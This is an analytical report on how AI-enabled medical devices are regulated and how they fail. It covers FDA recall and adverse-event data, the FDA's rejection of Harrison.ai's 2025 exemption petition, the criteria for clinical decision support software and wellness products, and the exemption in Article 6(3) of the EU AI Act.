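Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 as delays or loss of function. Most of the rest were physical or biochemical hazards. A diagnostic error doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm misread a scan. Lin and colleagues list an example for each recalled device, including flipped images, software that could open another patient's scans, and lubricating grease that left marks on head images. Some of the recalls had no particular connection with AI, such as those for a cracked probe handle, a weak battery and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. The list has one clear example of a diagnostic program with low sensitivity, meaning it missed too many cases.

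*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes listed in the FDA's database for recalls of AI-enabled and other 510(k) devices. These causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations.

| Cause | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639) | Other 510(k) devices (43,100) |
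|---|---|---|---|
| Any software cause | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Changes to software, process, labelling or supplier | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% | 9% |

The share of recalls with software causes was about five times as high for AI-enabled devices as for medical devices in general. The difference between AI-enabled devices and other software-related devices is small and could easily disappear once makers finish the 37 open investigations. Most of the software recalls had "software design" as their cause, a category that covers both badly trained models and ordinary programming mistakes. Changes caused only a slightly larger share of the AI recalls than of the others, which is a little surprising because developers can update AI products so easily.

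The recall data suggest that AI-enabled devices mostly fail in the same ways as other medical software and equipment. But makers and doctors are least likely to notice the faults most specific to AI, such as a gradual decline in accuracy or poor performance on one group of patients, so there would probably be few recalls for these faults even if they were common.

### Algorithm errors and use errors

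Reports in MAUDE show a different pattern for use error. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. Only 18 of the reports (7%) involved problems with how people used the device, but 10 of those 18 described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) about problems with the device itself. Reports of use problems were therefore about four times as likely to describe harm as reports of device problems.

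Errors by the algorithm were the main problem in 25 reports. Most of the others concerned the equipment that collects the data, such as a mammography machine that stopped mid-scan. More than half of the 43 reports of harm involved extra exposure to X-rays, usually because someone had to repeat a scan. Harm from the algorithm's mistakes seems to have been a small part of the total, though a missed cancer is much less likely to be reported than an aborted scan.

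The reporting rules may also partly explain the fourfold difference. They cover some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but people often wouldn't think to report the misuse of a working device if it caused no harm. The use problems in the database would then look more harmful than use problems usually are.

Several of the use problems came from a consumer heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but can't detect heart attacks. Five people used it during a heart attack and got a reading of "normal sinus rhythm", and at least one of them put off going to hospital. The maker called these use errors, since the label states this limit. But a person with chest pain who owns a heart monitor can be expected to use it. A device's regulatory category depends on its intended use, while the injury came from a use that the maker had ruled out.

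Recalls are likely to miss some use errors, because there may be nothing to recall when a doctor misuses a sound device. That may be why Chen and colleagues found use error behind only 2 of 162 AI recalls, while Ren and colleagues found usage problems in the reports and safety notices for 12 of 43 recalled devices. Adverse-event reports can be wrong about use error in either direction. Makers usually write the explanation and have a reason to blame the user, but Babic and colleagues also found many reports filed as malfunctions that described user mistakes, including a patient's use of expired test strips with a glucose meter.

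### A few products with most of the reports

Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of them and a consumer glucose meter for 275, together 63% of the total. They also say that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product codes account for 82%. Even 82% is very concentrated, though, and in the analysis of 266 reports one mammography machine accounted for 69%.

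This makes it risky to draw conclusions about AI-enabled devices in general. Mechanical faults look like the main problem in the 266 reports because one machine had so many of them. Most of the reports on the laboratory system concern microbes it misidentified, so misidentification looks much more important in Babic and colleagues' data. The makers with the most reports may also just be the most conscientious about reporting. A system for monitoring patients' heart signals had only two reports, but both described a failure to send an emergency alert.

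Many reports don't contain enough information to tell whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and found 108 that might be related to AI, plus 148 that lacked the detail needed to judge. The share related to AI could therefore be anywhere up to 60%. None of the reports in Babic and colleagues' sample gave the location of the event, although an AI program's accuracy can vary a lot between hospitals. Of these reports, 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

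Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) gives before-and-after figures for TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in roughly the next four years. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the product or its AI caused any injury. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations in each period, so wider use could account for some of the increase, and news coverage or lawsuits can prompt further reports. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation with access to the surgical records, but adverse-event reports probably can't establish more than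 that for a product like this.

### What the records say about sorting

Nearly all of these devices belong to one risk category, class II. Lin and colleagues list all 691 of theirs in it, and 97% of the devices in Ren and colleagues' data went through 510(k) review. Comparing these devices shows how risk varies within class II after review, but not whether the FDA was right to put AI products in that class or could safely exempt some of them.

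A regulator could still use the variation within the class to divide it more finely. Suppose the FDA had given extra review to every device with no reported clinical study or no information on whether one was done. By Ren and colleagues' figures, it would have reviewed 44% of all the devices and picked out 30 of the 43 that makers later recalled (70%). Hardware is a better warning sign on these figures, because extra review for every device that includes hardware would have picked out 29 of the 43 while covering only 26% of the devices.

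The low recall rate for standalone software, 2.1%, is weak evidence that the software is safe enough to exempt, because a tumour that a program misses may never be discovered. Makers can also fix software without a recall. *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 45% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Lee and colleagues left out updates that weren't labelled as recalls, some of which may have corrected faults that would have led to a recall in hardware.

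There is almost no evidence about exempt AI products. Windecker and colleagues' 903 devices included two that were exempt from 510(k) review, and neither had a recall. With only two devices, the 95% upper bound on the recall rate is 78%. Other exempt products may have had recalls or adverse-event reports, but these are hard to find. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, and researchers have to screen reports by hand. Software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device may have no FDA records at all.

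Exempting more AI products would also make studies like these harder to repeat. Lee et al. and Windecker et al. used the summaries that the FDA publishes after reviewing a submission to find out which devices had clinical studies. Exempt devices have no such summaries, so researchers would have no comparable public record of whether anyone had tested them on patients.

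## Whether one clearance can justify exempting later products

Regulators could also sort products by developer, on the theory that a company which has already taken one product through review needs less checking than a newcomer. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading scans, asked the FDA to do this for some radiology software. The FDA refused in April 2026. Its reasons, the public comments and the company's reply are the best available guide to whether a developer's record can replace review.

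### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered four types of class II software that help radiologists read scans.

| Device type | What the software does | Earlier clearance that would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Diagnosis | Scores how suspicious a spot is after the radiologist has picked it out | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
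| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds suspicious spots and assesses them | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Triage | Alerts radiologists to scans that they should read first | Triage only |

A company with one qualifying clearance could have sold further products of these types without a new 510(k). In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, Harrison.ai put the affected product codes at about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list. For three of the types, a clearance for one would also have counted for the other two. The stated reason, quoted by the radiology journalist Carey in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, was that their special controls are "largely aligned".

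In return, the maker would have had to monitor the product's performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions for use inside the program. The maker could have sold the device only to sites that train their staff on it, and the main users would have needed to be able to interpret the images without it. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the existing special controls and the quality, registration and listing rules would have stayed in force.

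Harrison.ai mainly wanted more freedom in how it tested its products. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's example of a single study covering many findings, which is closer to how radiologists work than a separate study for each finding. The company said the American route to market was "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI".

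Some observers thought the FDA might agree. The Trump administration had promised to remove barriers for AI companies. The agency had just hired Rick Abramson, former chief medical officer of Annalise.ai (now Harrison.ai), to head its digital health centre, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*. But the FDA's 16-page answer rejected the whole proposal. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, called it "thorough and complete".

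### Whether competence carries over

*FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, quotes the central premise of Harrison.ai's petition, that a clearance reflects "proficiency in processes" that apply to every device a company develops in the same way. This is plausible up to a point, because a company that has been through review has a quality system, people who know the rules, and some practice in collecting and labelling scans. Lunit, another radiology AI company, similarly argued in its comments that repeating the 510(k) for each minor update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety".

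The FDA replied that a clearance is a finding about a device, not about the company. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey quotes the agency's warning that a company holding a clearance may not have experience with the processes behind the cleared device. This could happen if, for example, the company bought the product from another firm.

The FDA's best evidence came from its own records on all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every submission on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had an authorised product of the same general kind, so going through review once had not taught them to test the next product to the FDA's satisfaction.

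The finding weakens the petition's case, but it doesn't show that experience is worthless. A hold rate of 100% can't distinguish good companies from bad ones, because the rate would be the same if newcomers had ten serious problems each and experienced companies had one small one. The rate also covers only products that the FDA eventually cleared, so it wouldn't show whether newcomers gave up or were refused more often.

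The holds make a clearance a weaker sign of competence, because the FDA helps careless companies pass. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 companies are careful and 40 are careless. After the FDA sends submissions back for correction, 95% of the careful companies and 80% of the careless ones are cleared. Of the 89 cleared companies, 57 (64%) are careful, compared with 60% of all companies. The FDA has therefore learned almost nothing about which companies it can trust, even if every cleared device is sound. A clearance without a hold would be a better sign, but no product under that code had received one.

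Experience may also be specific to a task. According to Carey, the FDA listed several things that might not transfer from one use to another: the expertise needed to understand the clinical work, how a company collects a representative set of scans, and how it establishes the right answer for each scan. Testing whether software finds a spot also differs from testing whether it scores a spot correctly, so the agency objected to letting clearance for one count towards the other. The Radiological Society of North America, which opposed the petition, said that a model trained on mammograms may do badly on lung nodules, and warned the FDA against "conflating engineering capability with clinical validity" (RSNA, 2026).

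The American College of Radiology (2026) worried that a company could get its first clearance with an easy product and then use the exemption for much harder ones. It suggested requiring an earlier clearance for the same device type, with a similar kind of model and in a related area of medicine. Clearance for chest CT software could then qualify a company to sell abdominal CT software under the exemption, but clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays could not qualify it to sell software for three-dimensional chest CT. Clearance for a narrow model also could not qualify it to sell a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product did a similarly narrow task.

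These limits would make a record more informative, but they would also narrow the exemption. A company with a cleared product for chest X-rays would get little help entering other fields. Harrison.ai's original version of the exemption was too broad. As Mintz points out, its logic could apply to every class II device, since nearly all makers of such devices can say they follow the same processes each time.

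### Whether radiologists can see the errors

One of the FDA's exemption factors is whether users will notice a harmful change in a device before it hurts anyone. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. Radiologists can see some errors. For example, if a program marks a pacemaker as a tumour, the radiologist will ignore the mark.

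The FDA's counterexample was screening mammography. Doctors often can't diagnose breast cancer from the images alone, so when the software marks a suspicious spot, the radiologist can't be certain it is right without putting the patient through a biopsy. If the spot is ambiguous, the radiologist's own opinion isn't an independent check on the software, and ambiguous spots are where a second opinion would be most useful.

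A radiologist would struggle to notice a decline in a program's accuracy, even after eventually learning the truth about every patient. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers and an update lowers this to 80%. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, with cancer in 5 of every 1,000, will see 25 cancers. The program would miss an average of 2.5 of them before the update and 5 afterwards. But even without a decline, it would miss five or more in about one year out of ten. To have a good chance of telling the two detection rates apart, the radiologist would need results for about 85 cancers, which means 17,000 mammograms, or more than three years of work. A registry that pooled the work of 100 such radiologists would have enough mammograms in about two weeks, although confirming the diagnoses would take longer.

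Older mammography software gives some evidence that radiologists don't always filter out a program's mistakes. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites a large analysis of mammograms that radiologists read with and without the software. It did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the overall rate of cancer detection, and some radiologists found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. If they could have ignored its errors, it shouldn't have made them worse. That software used fixed rules and was less capable than current models. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but radiologists may trust it more and check it less.

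The best reason for wanting the software is that radiologists miss things too. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, describes an experimental product that drafts whole radiology reports. In an internal test, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, so both missed the other 37%. In a separate pilot study, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. That would be a large benefit in an overloaded hospital, but it is unclear how much of the saved time radiologists had spent looking carefully at the scan. The petition does not cover this product, and the FDA has not cleared it.

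### Whether monitoring can replace review

Harrison.ai pointed out that few adverse events had involved these types of software. According to Aguilar, the FDA answered that performance failures such as false positives aren't documented as adverse events, and that its own review may be one reason for the low numbers.

The American College of Radiology explained that reports are missing because radiologists who disagree with the software rarely think it worth interrupting their work to file one with MAUDE. They write down the correct interpretation and move on to the next scan, so few other people learn about the errors they catch.

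In November 2026 Harrison.ai said that it had processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents. If people had recognised and reported every serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about one in five million studies. If people report only 0.5% of them, as in the Australian estimate, about 600 serious incidents could have happened without any being reported. Although the record is good evidence against frequent, obvious disasters, it is weak evidence about accuracy.

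The petition would have added active monitoring, which is much better than waiting for complaints. The FDA objected mainly that each company would have assessed its own product's risk and decided what monitoring was enough. Officials would have had no procedure for evaluating the plans. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the agency as calling this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

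The FDA also lacks a strong system of its own for monitoring devices after sale. According to a 2024 GAO report cited in STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices on* (2026), the FDA itself considers this surveillance inadequate. Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, called the monitoring of AI by the FDA and hospitals "woefully insufficient".

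Hospitals would have had to validate and monitor the exempt products themselves. Radiologists who wrote to the American College of Radiology pointed out that nobody pays them to do this. Large hospitals might manage it, but small practices would have to rely on the maker's claims. The college therefore wanted companies to sell exempt products only to sites that had joined an independent national registry. This would solve much of the problem in the mammogram example. The college runs such a registry, so it would probably benefit from the requirement.

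### How the software does on the FDA's four factors

The FDA also applied its usual four exemption factors and decided against the petition. Its case seems stronger on some factors than on others.

Evidence is mostly missing on the first factor, the device's history of false claims and inherent risks. There are few reports of harm, but there would be few whether or not the device was causing harm. The National Center for Health Research argues that for many devices nobody can know whether they have a significant history of problems. That is fair, though it would count against exempting almost any device.

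The holds matter most for the second factor, whether the characteristics that make the software safe and effective are well established. If experienced companies keep getting their performance testing wrong, it is hard to argue that these characteristics are well understood. The FDA concluded that the necessary characteristics were not yet well established across all uses. That wording leaves room for a narrower petition about one mature use, such as software that looks for a single condition on a single kind of scan.

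The software does worst on the third factor, detectable changes. A petitioner could try to satisfy it by showing that a particular change wouldn't materially raise the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but the proposal covered entirely new products as well as small changes.

On the fourth factor, the FDA found that changes could affect a device's classification. This looks like its weakest argument, because the general limits on exemptions already require review of a product with a different intended use. But that works only if the company recognises that the intended use is different. The American College of Radiology expected some companies to choose the wrong product code, by accident or on purpose, and wanted the FDA to check the code when a company lists an exempt device.

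None of the four factors concerns the maker. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that it could not legally grant the exemption and that doing so would be against the public interest. Harrison.ai thought the FDA already had the authority and pointed to a partial exemption from 2018. If the FDA is right, Congress would have to change the law before a company's record could replace a review.

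### Who supported the petition

Becker's Hospital Review reported more than 45 public comments, and Carey says that most of them opposed the proposal. Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, sorted 20 of the comments and found that six commenters were in favour, six were against and eight would accept an exemption with conditions. Both accounts could be right if many of the conditional supporters opposed the petition as written. Innolitics counts the American College of Radiology as an opponent, but in its letter the college neither endorsed nor rejected the idea. It made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version.

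The supporters included Lunit and Quibim, two companies that sell radiology AI. Quibim wanted the exemption to come with compulsory transparency and training for users. Both companies' support is unsurprising, since the exemption also gives companies with a clearance an advantage over companies without one. Lunit listed this as a benefit, saying the rule would keep out "unproven manufacturers".

RevealDx had received an FDA clearance that same month but asked the agency to reject the petition entirely. It argued that surveillance of such products is not well established and that exempting diagnostic software could be dangerous. Like the companies that opposed the 2021 proposal, it may also have wanted its competitors to stay under review. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also opposed the petition. The coalition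 said that FDA review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", a claim that the holds partly support.

RSNA opposed the exemption but agreed that the current rules fit AI badly. It wanted the FDA to strengthen and require predetermined change control plans, which let companies make changes that officials have reviewed in advance. The FDA also recommended these plans to Harrison.ai as an alternative.

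### The company's reply

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai responded to the FDA by drawing a different conclusion from the agency's evidence on holds. It argued that if every submission ends up on hold, including those from companies that have succeeded before, the fault may lie in what the FDA expects and not in the companies. Harrison.ai describes the finding as covering all submissions filed, while Carey's account of the letter limits it to those the FDA cleared, but the argument works for either version.

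Harrison.ai mainly criticises reader studies, in which several radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. These studies are expensive, and they are better suited to programs that look for one finding than to programs that look for a hundred. The company supports a suggestion from the public comments that the FDA rely mainly on standalone tests, which compare the software's answers with the correct diagnoses. It also wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries and to count the time radiologists save as a clinical benefit.

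The American College of Radiology, whose members would use these products, partly agrees. It wrote that if only people who can interpret scans on their own may use the software, reader studies may matter less and the FDA could consider relying on standalone accuracy. However, a standalone test can't show whether radiologists depend too much on the software, which may be what went wrong with the older mammography programs.

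Harrison.ai also argues that the delay harms patients. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. In rural hospitals, a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread for a long time, and a treatable cancer may be missed. By April 2026 the company had nine clearances covering 13 uses, the first from 2022. At that pace, clearing 100 findings one by one would take more than twenty years. This estimate is crude because a company can submit several findings together, but it shows why a maker of broad software would find the process frustrating.

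Such companies can still use the ordinary 510(k) route, through which the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which runs on a foundation model, was later cleared the same way. These clearances don't refute the complaint, though, because a product built on a broad model can still be limited to a short list of permitted findings.

Harrison.ai's most original point is that some of the burden of review goes unrecorded. The FDA tracks refusals and withdrawn applications, but it doesn't systematically track companies that respond to its feedback by removing findings or narrowing what the product is for. Innolitics reports that AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim also said their American products were materially narrower than their European ones. Needless reviews would then be as hard to count as false exemptions, because nobody reports the features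 that companies remove. Harrison.ai concedes that removing a finding may sometimes be appropriate. Review is useful when it leads a company to remove a finding that its software detects poorly.

### What data would settle the disagreement

The FDA could use files it already has to test whether a developer's record predicts faults in its later submissions. For each submission, independent experts who didn't know the company would judge whether the hold uncovered a real fault in the software, a gap in the testing, or only missing paperwork. The FDA could then compare companies with and without an earlier clearance for the same device type. If 40% of newcomers' submissions and 20% of experienced companies' submissions had real faults, about 80 submissions in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would also test the company's reply, because a large share of paperwork holds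 would mean the FDA was demanding too much or explaining its requirements badly.

To measure how well radiologists catch the software's errors, researchers could take scans with known diagnoses, plant mistakes in the software's output, and count how often radiologists accepted them. The mistakes would need to include missed findings as well as false alarms, and radiologists would need to read the scans at normal working speed. If they corrected nearly all the mistakes, the FDA's objection about undetectable errors would be much weaker, although detecting a slow decline in accuracy would still require pooled data.

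The dispute about shrinking products can also be tested. Companies could give an independent laboratory the full versions they sell in Europe to run on American scans with confirmed diagnoses. If the software did badly on the findings removed for the American market, the FDA was right to press the companies. If it did well, American patients are losing something useful, and the FDA should change its testing requirements for every company, including those with no earlier clearance.

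## Exemptions that developers apply to themselves

Harrison.ai had to ask the FDA for an exemption, but many other developers of medical AI don't have to ask anyone. If a developer concludes that its software meets conditions Congress wrote in 2016, it can start selling the software without any official's agreement. The EU's AI Act will let developers make a similar decision about some systems used in hiring, education and other sensitive areas, but they will have to leave a record of the decision.

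### Four criteria for decision-support software

Decision-support software gives health professionals information or advice about their patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29, explains when the Cures Act excludes such software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

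1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support a health professional, or give the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
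4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

All four criteria concern what the maker intends. Software could meet the fourth even if busy doctors never open the explanation, as long as the maker gave them what they need to check the software.

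The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It classes five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor as a pattern, but a doctor's note that the patient shows signs of an irregular rhythm as medical information. Developers can probably apply these two criteria fairly consistently, since they know whether their program takes in images or heart signals.

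The third criterion rules out software that advises patients or their carers. The sleep-and-mood chatbot therefore can't use this exclusion, whatever advice it gives.

The fourth criterion takes the most judgement. The FDA recommends that makers list the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and show the doctor which of the patient's data were missing. It also considers how much time the doctor has, because people rely too much on automated advice, especially when they are in a hurry. But makers can use other methods. At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials acknowledged that the agency has no specific advice on how to test whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. They also confirmed that software built on a large language model can meet the fourth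 criterion if it allows that review. That will be hard to judge, because a language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong recommendation, and the reason may not match how the model arrived at the recommendation.

Congress left two ways to keep dangerous software under regulation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. The health secretary can also end the exclusion for a particular function, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary would need evidence for that finding, but makers of excluded software don't have to report injuries.

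### When only one answer is appropriate

Until January 2026, the FDA treated decision-support software as a device if it gave the doctor a single specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA's guidance imposed conditions that weren't in the statute.

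The FDA still thinks a program that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

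Under the old policy, if only one drug suited a patient, a developer could avoid regulation by adding worse drugs to the list. Removing that incentive is reasonable.

The new policy doesn't say who decides that only one option is appropriate. The National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge this, so in practice the developer will decide. Sometimes the software will decide for each patient. In another of the FDA's examples, a program lists several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the program wrongly rules out an alternative, the doctor sees only one diagnosis. That is probably the most dangerous mistake such a program can make, and it also means the product doesn't meet the condition for enforcement discretion. Whether the product qualifies therefore depends on its accuracy, which a review would have tested.

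Suppose a program gives each of 10,000 patients a single diagnosis, and for 98% of them the alternatives are improbable. The other 200 patients get one diagnosis when their doctors should consider at least two. The FDA hasn't set a threshold, so nobody can tell whether 98% is good enough.

Even lawyers describe the policy differently from the FDA. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, treats single-recommendation tools as software that is not a device. The FDA considers them devices but doesn't intend to enforce the law against their makers. The difference matters little today, because the FDA's discretion covers all the requirements of the device law, presumably including injury reporting. It would matter if the products turned out to be dangerous. The FDA could end its discretion by revising the guidance, but regulating excluded software again would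 take an order from the health secretary or a new law.

### Close pairs

The FDA's guidance includes many examples of software on either side of the line. Some examples on opposite sides are similar enough to test whether the line is based on risk.

| No FDA review | Regulated as a device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Reads the image to produce the findings | Input |
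| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Time to think |
| Chooses between conservative care and a surgeon for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Time to think |
| Suggests follow-up for a patient with lung disease from age and average daily steps | Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure | Specific answer and time to think |
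| Suggests more frequent breast screening from family history, earlier results and a gene test | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its inputs clearly | Disclosure |

Both radiology tools could put the same wrong diagnosis into the same report. They are treated differently because the radiologist using the first has already looked at the scan and written down what it shows, so a diagnosis that doesn't fit should stand out. A radiologist using the second may see the software's findings before forming an opinion. The distinction makes sense if radiologists read the draft carefully.

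Developers can also split a product into two programs so that the FDA reviews only one. The FDA counts a summary of the output of legally marketed image-reading software as medical information. A developer could therefore get clearance for a program that finds abnormalities and pass a summary of its output to an unreviewed program that suggests what they mean. The patient's diagnosis would depend on both programs. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right for only about 90% of patients.

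For the heart-risk tools, the FDA's concern is whether a doctor has time to check the advice. At the March town hall, an official explained that the 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion for this reason, but that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails it. Use in intensive care doesn't automatically make software a device either. The FDA leaves alone a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. The guidance doesn't set a cutoff between 24 hours and 90 days, so developers have to work out for themselves when a prediction stops being urgent.

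Urgency can also make a program a device, even if it works only from a radiologist's written report and not from the images. One example is a program that tells the doctor whether to give a suspected stroke patient a particular drug or transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

The time a doctor has to think is worth considering, but it isn't the same as risk. An error in a 24-hour prediction can kill someone tomorrow, but an error in a long-term prediction may affect many more people. In a hypothetical example, a long-term risk calculator used for a million patients wrongly puts 2% of them in the low-risk group. If treatment would have prevented a heart attack in one in 50 of those 20,000 patients, the calculator causes 400 avoidable heart attacks. The doctors had plenty of time to check each result, but they would have needed data on thousands of patients to see that the calculator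 was wrong. Hardly anyone would connect a heart attack with a score from several years earlier.

The developer could probably make the second product in the breast-screening pair exempt by disclosing more information. The FDA assumes that the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and told doctors its purpose and summary performance. The product is still a device because doctors can't see which information it takes from the record, how the developer separated its training and test data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Disclosing this would help a careful doctor and might embarrass a developer whose testing was poor, but it wouldn't make the software more accurate.

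### Wellness products

The chatbot would have to qualify as a wellness product instead. The FDA has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, including physical ones such as wristbands, in addition to the Cures Act's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. It revised this policy on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2019 version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

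To qualify under the policy, a product must be low-risk and intended only for general wellness. Its maker can say the product helps people sleep better or get fit. The maker can also mention a disease if doctors generally accept that a healthy lifestyle reduces the risk of that disease or helps people live with it.

The revision gave makers of wearables more freedom. A wristband can now estimate blood pressure without review if its maker offers the estimate only for wellness and doesn't present the product as a way to diagnose disease or replace an authorised device. The product also must not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease, according to Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy*. But the revised policy doesn't specify how much validation is enough, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes.

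Even under the FDA's proposed exemption, the maker of an ordinary blood pressure cuff would have to report injuries and meet the other general controls. Strangely, the maker of the wristband would have none of these duties in practice, although its technology is newer and people could use its readings in the same way. Someone with high blood pressure who gets a reassuring reading from the wristband may well skip a dose or a check-up, even if the packaging says the product is for wellness.

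The chatbot's status also depends on how its developer describes it. It is probably a wellness product if the developer says it helps users "unwind before bed", but it is a device if the developer says it treats insomnia, even though a user with insomnia might have the same conversation in both cases. A general-purpose model can also move from wellness advice to treatment in the middle of a conversation, whatever its developer intended.

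### How the EU's Article 6(3) works

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product requiring outside assessment under existing EU safety law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The duties of developers of high-risk systems include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible.

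On its own, Annex III would cover some harmless software. A program that sorts job applications by file type is used in employment, but it doesn't decide who gets a job. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the middle column follow those in the Act's introductory recitals, and the right-hand column gives similar systems that would probably stay high-risk.

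| Condition | Probably released | Probably still high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts incoming documents into categories | Ranks job applications by quality |
| Improves completed human work | Polishes the language of a finished document | Writes the assessment in the document |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the result | Checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the usual pattern | Marks the exams |
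| Prepares for an assessment | Translates or indexes the documents in a case | Recommends how to decide the case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. Without the profiling rule, a bank could argue that a credit score only prepares for an assessment, because an employee makes the final decision. In practice, the employee may have little reason to depart from the score, which would then largely determine the decision.

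The profiling rule is probably harder to get around than the four conditions. A developer can redescribe a ranking tool as "preparatory", but has to change what the software computes to stop it from profiling people. Some cases will still be hard to classify. A program that copies each applicant's years of experience into a table probably isn't profiling anyone, but one that adds a column for "relevant experience" might be.

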